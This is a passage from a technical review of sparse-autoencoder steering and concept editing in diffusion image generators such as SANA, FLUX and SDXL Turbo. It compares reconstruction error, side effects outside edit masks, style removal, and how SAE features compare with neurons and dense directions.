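Passing numbers through an SAE changes them even if nobody edits a feature. Suppose a layer holds (3.0, 1.0) at some position and the SAE rebuilds this as (2.8, 1.1). A program that replaces the layer's numbers with the SAE's version introduces this kind of error at every position it processes. Any resulting distortion would look like a side effect of editing the feature.

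One can avoid this by keeping the original numbers and adding only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + D(s′ − s)

If the coefficients s′ equal s, the edit changes nothing. Xu and colleagues use this kind of edit to suppress styles. Elsewhere, both they and Surkov and colleagues only add a feature's direction, and that is also safe in this respect.

By contrast, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) replace the numbers for a word with the SAE's decoded version in *SAEdit*. They write that a zero-strength edit recovers the original, but by their formula this is exactly true only if the SAE makes no error. To isolate a feature's effect in this method, one should compare the edited picture with the zero-strength picture, and report separately how far the zero-strength picture is from the original.

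The error can be large even when explained variance, the usual score, looks good. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the numbers that the SAE reproduces. Many of the SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained on the middle layer of the generator SANA-Sprint score about 0.96, which means a typical error of √0.04, or 20% of the typical variation. An SAE from *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* scores only 0.47, which means an error of 73%.

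A low reconstruction error doesn't mean that a sparse autoencoder's features are useful. One autoencoder in the D-Scope study had an explained variance of 0.9997 but used only 1.5% of its 18,432 features.

### Blocks with different roles

Surkov and colleagues found that the blocks of SDXL Turbo have different roles. Based on examples and interventions, they named three of them the "composition", "detail" and "style" blocks. The composition block is on the path down to the coarsest grid, and the detail and style blocks are on the path back up. The role of a fourth block, at the coarsest point, is less clear.

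They tested these roles with RIEBench, a benchmark of 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" in one and "bunny" in the other. The model starts both pictures from the same noise. A segmentation network masks the pig and the bunny, and the program subtracts some features inside one mask and adds features from the other. Features in the detail block worked best for adding, deleting or changing objects, and those in the style block for changing colours, backgrounds and styles.

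The choice of block therefore probably affects which side effects to expect. A change to the composition block might rearrange the scene, while a change to the style block might tint it. RIEBench doesn't measure this directly, because it uses LPIPS to compare the whole edited picture with the original, and a larger bunny counts the same as a damaged background. Surkov and colleagues also paint features into pictures, but they show only selected examples and give no figure for change outside the mask.

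Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied a similar method to FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model. They worked mainly at layer 18, about halfway through the model, and added one feature's direction inside a rectangle. Steering at every step caused noticeable artifacts, so for the published pictures they steered only the first five of seven steps. They show only selected pictures and don't measure change outside the rectangle.

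The effect depended on the prompt. A feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with a prompt like "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove only small details. FLUX seems to limit what an edit can do in an unsuitable context, like the church generator that put doors on buildings but not in the sky.

### Edits through the text encoder

Kamenetsky and colleagues edit only the numbers that represent the prompt. They train an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of T5, a text encoder that both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use. To find a direction for laughing, they compare prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", keep the features that show the largest proportional increase, and combine the results from 100 pairs of prompts. They then add the direction to the numbers for one word, such as "woman".

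An edit restricted to one word can still change several properties. In a published example, making a woman look angry also changed her hair colour, her necklace and the texture of her dress. The researchers prevented this by starting with a very weak edit and increasing it exponentially over the denoising steps, up to a cap of 15 times the base strength. Early steps set the layout and later ones add detail, so a late edit is less likely to change the scene. This example was hand-picked too.

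They also compared the method with four others on 432 edits of 63 pictures, at several strengths. They plotted LPIPS against a score for how well each picture matched the requested change, so side effects can be compared at the same intended effect. Their method did best. In a user study with 390 responses, people preferred it for preserving the original picture 59% to 73% of the time, depending on the competitor. If the responses were split evenly among the four competitors, the standard error would be about five percentage points, so the two lowest results (59% and 60%) are weak evidence of an advantage.

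Some side effects remained. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the SAE can't separate concepts that the image model itself links. That is plausible for beards, since few photographs show women with them, but the SAE or the prompts used to find the direction could also have introduced the link.

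Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 through the second-to-last layer of its text encoder. They strengthened one feature, such as "elderly" or "sunglasses", in the prompt and pushed the guidance away from its opposite. Over 100 combinations of prompt and feature, they used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the text:

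| Picture | Text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus the new attribute | 0.228 |

Steering reduced the match with the original prompt by 0.048, to 0.216. Adding the attribute to the text raised the score to 0.228. The researchers emphasise this rise, which shows that the attribute appeared, but it recovered only a quarter of the loss. The steered pictures had probably lost other things in the prompt. Scoring the original picture against the longer text would help to confirm this, because adding a word can lower the similarity by itself. The researchers found Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, much harder to steer, and many of the features that their SAE learned for it had no clear meaning.

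### When a change enters the picture

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* follows activations through the denoising process of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers recorded the activations of one attention layer in the middle of the network at six of the 50 steps. A linear formula could predict 67% of the variation in these activations from those at the previous recorded step, about ten steps earlier. The researchers subtracted this predictable part and trained an SAE on the rest, so that each feature would mainly describe what the earlier step didn't predict.

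They then switched the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at four different times in each of 290 pairs. Early switches changed the picture far more than late ones. For the most affected tenth of pictures, a masked version of LPIPS was at least 0.63 after a switch at step 9, but only 0.04 after one at step 39. Using the five features that changed most, they identified the time of the switch correctly in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

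The same method could help show when a side effect begins. If a worktop began to lighten in the step after someone inserted a window, the early composition of the scene might be responsible. If it began to lighten near the end, the model would more likely have added the change along with the fine detail. The researchers didn't test this, and they caution that their features show when and where something changes but not what causes it.

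These results help explain why Kamenetsky and colleagues keep early edits weak. Shabalin and colleagues instead steered early and stopped before the end, but they edited the numbers that represent the picture, not those that represent the text, so neither schedule is a general rule.

### Measuring change outside the mask

The best measurements of non-local effects come from Xu and colleagues, who tested 1,000 edits, such as turning a green dress red or a wooden chair into a metal one. They intervened at layer 14 of SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which need only one step to generate an image, and of SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was derived.

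For each edit, they chose one SAE feature whose most strongly activating image patches matched the request. They added its direction inside a mask of the object at ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5 times the typical size of the activations at that layer. They measured side effects by computing LPIPS over pixels more than 12 pixels outside the mask.

For comparison, they also used a dense direction, which may change all 1,152 units of the layer. To find it, they generated a second picture from a prompt that described the intended result and took the difference between the average activations in the two objects. The table also shows what happened when they only changed the prompt. In each cell, the first number is the improvement in how well the object matches the request, multiplied by 1,000, and the second is the LPIPS outside the mask. The SAE figures are for the type of SAE that usually gave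 the largest improvement.

| Intervention | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | 33.4; 0.166 | 21.7; 0.052 | 30.0; 0.242 |
| Dense direction | 38.8; 0.147 | 29.0; 0.060 | 34.8; 0.219 |
| New prompt | 37.9; 0.393 | 36.4; 0.290 | 39.3; 0.421 |

Both kinds of masked edit disturbed the surroundings much less than a new prompt did. But the single SAE feature was no more local than the dense direction. It caused 17% to 31% more change outside the mask per unit of improvement, based on a simple ratio of the two. The dense direction was a strong baseline because it used information from the finished target picture.

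The changes outside the edited area are probably larger than a careful user would get. For each edit, the researchers reported the strength that gave the greatest improvement, however much it affected the rest of the picture. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't improve the dress but nearly doubled the change outside it.

The coarse grid may also explain part of the difference between the models. One position covers 32×32 pixels in SANA-Sprint and 16×16 in Nitro. If positions on the object's edge count as inside the mask, the edit can reach well past the 12-pixel margin in SANA-Sprint but barely past it in Nitro. Some of the measured change would then be next to the object rather than far from it.

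SANA showed more change outside the edited area than SANA-Sprint did with the same features, as we would expect if repeated denoising spreads an edit. But the two models also have different weights, which could explain the difference. A better test would run one model with the same total edit strength spread over different numbers of steps.

Choosing a more relevant feature didn't reliably reduce side effects. Xu and colleagues compared searching for "red dress" with searching for what distinguishes "red dress" from "dress". The second method always improved the dress more, but in SANA it also increased the change outside the dress for all 15 SAEs. They suggest that the patches show what activates a feature, whereas the side effects depend on how its direction affects later layers.

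### Removing styles and objects

Removal shows the trade-off between strength and damage more clearly. Xu and colleagues tried to suppress ten artistic styles, each with a single feature. Where the feature's activation was high enough, they multiplied it by a negative number, and they kept the SAE's error in place. They used classifiers to check whether the style had gone, whether the other nine styles survived, and whether objects in plain pictures were still recognisable. As a control, they used the feature for a different style.

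| Generator and SAE | Target style gone | Other styles kept | Objects recognised | Target gone with the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, gentler | 53.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, stronger | 89.0% | 52.6% | 57.8% | 49.5% |
| Nitro, gentler | 44.0% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 1.2% |
| Nitro, stronger | 86.0% | 50.8% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The gentler intervention on SANA-Sprint was quite selective, but nearly half of the pictures still had the target style. Before any intervention, the classifier recognised the ten styles 96.5% of the time, an error rate of 3.5%. Compared with that baseline, the other styles were practically unaffected, and changing the wrong feature had no measurable effect. In the stronger versions, even changing the wrong feature removed the style about half the time, which suggests general damage to the pictures.

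The results behind these averages vary widely by style and model. In SANA-Sprint, the gentler method removed the Mosaic style every time but Neon Lines only 2.5% of the time, while in Nitro it removed Neon Lines in 90% of pictures. Xu and colleagues also chose the gentler SAEs using the same pictures they report results on, so results on new pictures might be slightly worse.

Objects can be spread over several SAE features, just as they can be over several units. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, found that suppressing one feature in SDXL Turbo's composition block removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches was not enough to remove them. They also found that stronger suppression could distort the picture or damage unrelated concepts. They support these findings only with selected examples.

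The full method suppresses several features and then retrains one block to reproduce the result. The retraining target is the SAE's decoded output, so it includes the reconstruction error as well as the intended removal. To limit side effects, the method also trains the block to keep its original output for prompts without the concept.

### Are SAE features more separable than units?

SAEs are meant to find separate directions for concepts that single units mix together. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses sparse features to separate concepts in this way, but relies on earlier work for the claim that neurons often have several unrelated meanings. Xiahou and colleagues argue that methods which target neurons damage other content because of this mixing. Their evidence is that existing removal methods often reduce picture quality, but those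 methods differ in many ways besides their choice of neurons or features.

In a transformer, the closest counterpart to a GAN unit is a neuron in a feed-forward layer. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers (a direction), scaled by its activity, to the layer's output. Turning on a neuron is therefore much like adding an SAE feature, but the two may differ in how well their directions match the concepts that people want to change.

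RIEBench has the most direct comparison. Surkov and colleagues transferred either SAE features or neurons between pictures, and found that SAE features allowed finer control over what was transferred. Some of the difference could come from editing in different places, because each block has 51,200 neurons spread over ten feed-forward layers, whereas the SAE works on the block's total contribution. The LPIPS scores also don't show whether the neurons did more damage outside the mask.

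Shabalin and colleagues compared how easy neurons and SAE features are to describe. They had a language model that can interpret pictures describe what activated each neuron or feature, then used a separate run of the model to try to recognise matching pictures from the description. SAE features generally scored higher, although a few neurons scored extremely well. These neurons responded to connected areas of the picture with a consistent meaning. The researchers think they probably help to create the picture, but didn't test this by switching them on or off.

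SAE features look less impressive when compared with dense directions. Besides the D-Scope results, the temporal SAE study compared several methods at the same overall LPIPS. At an LPIPS of 0.15, its SAE features improved the match with the target prompt by 0.184 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.304), compared with 0.139 (0.018 to 0.259) for a dense direction. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

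SAE features are therefore easier to interpret than most neurons, and probably better for fine control, but there is no good evidence that they cause fewer side effects. A fair test would edit the same layer with the best neuron and the best SAE feature for each concept, adjust both edits until they changed the target equally, and compare the changes in the rest of the picture. No published study appears to have done this.

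The features also depend on how researchers train the SAE. In the temporal study, when the researchers subtracted the predictable part before training, 64% of the features were concentrated at one stage of denoising, compared with 4% when they trained on the original numbers. Xu and colleagues note that, in language models, SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features from different random starting points. A side effect that appears to link two concepts with one SAE might therefore disappear with another SAE for the same image model.
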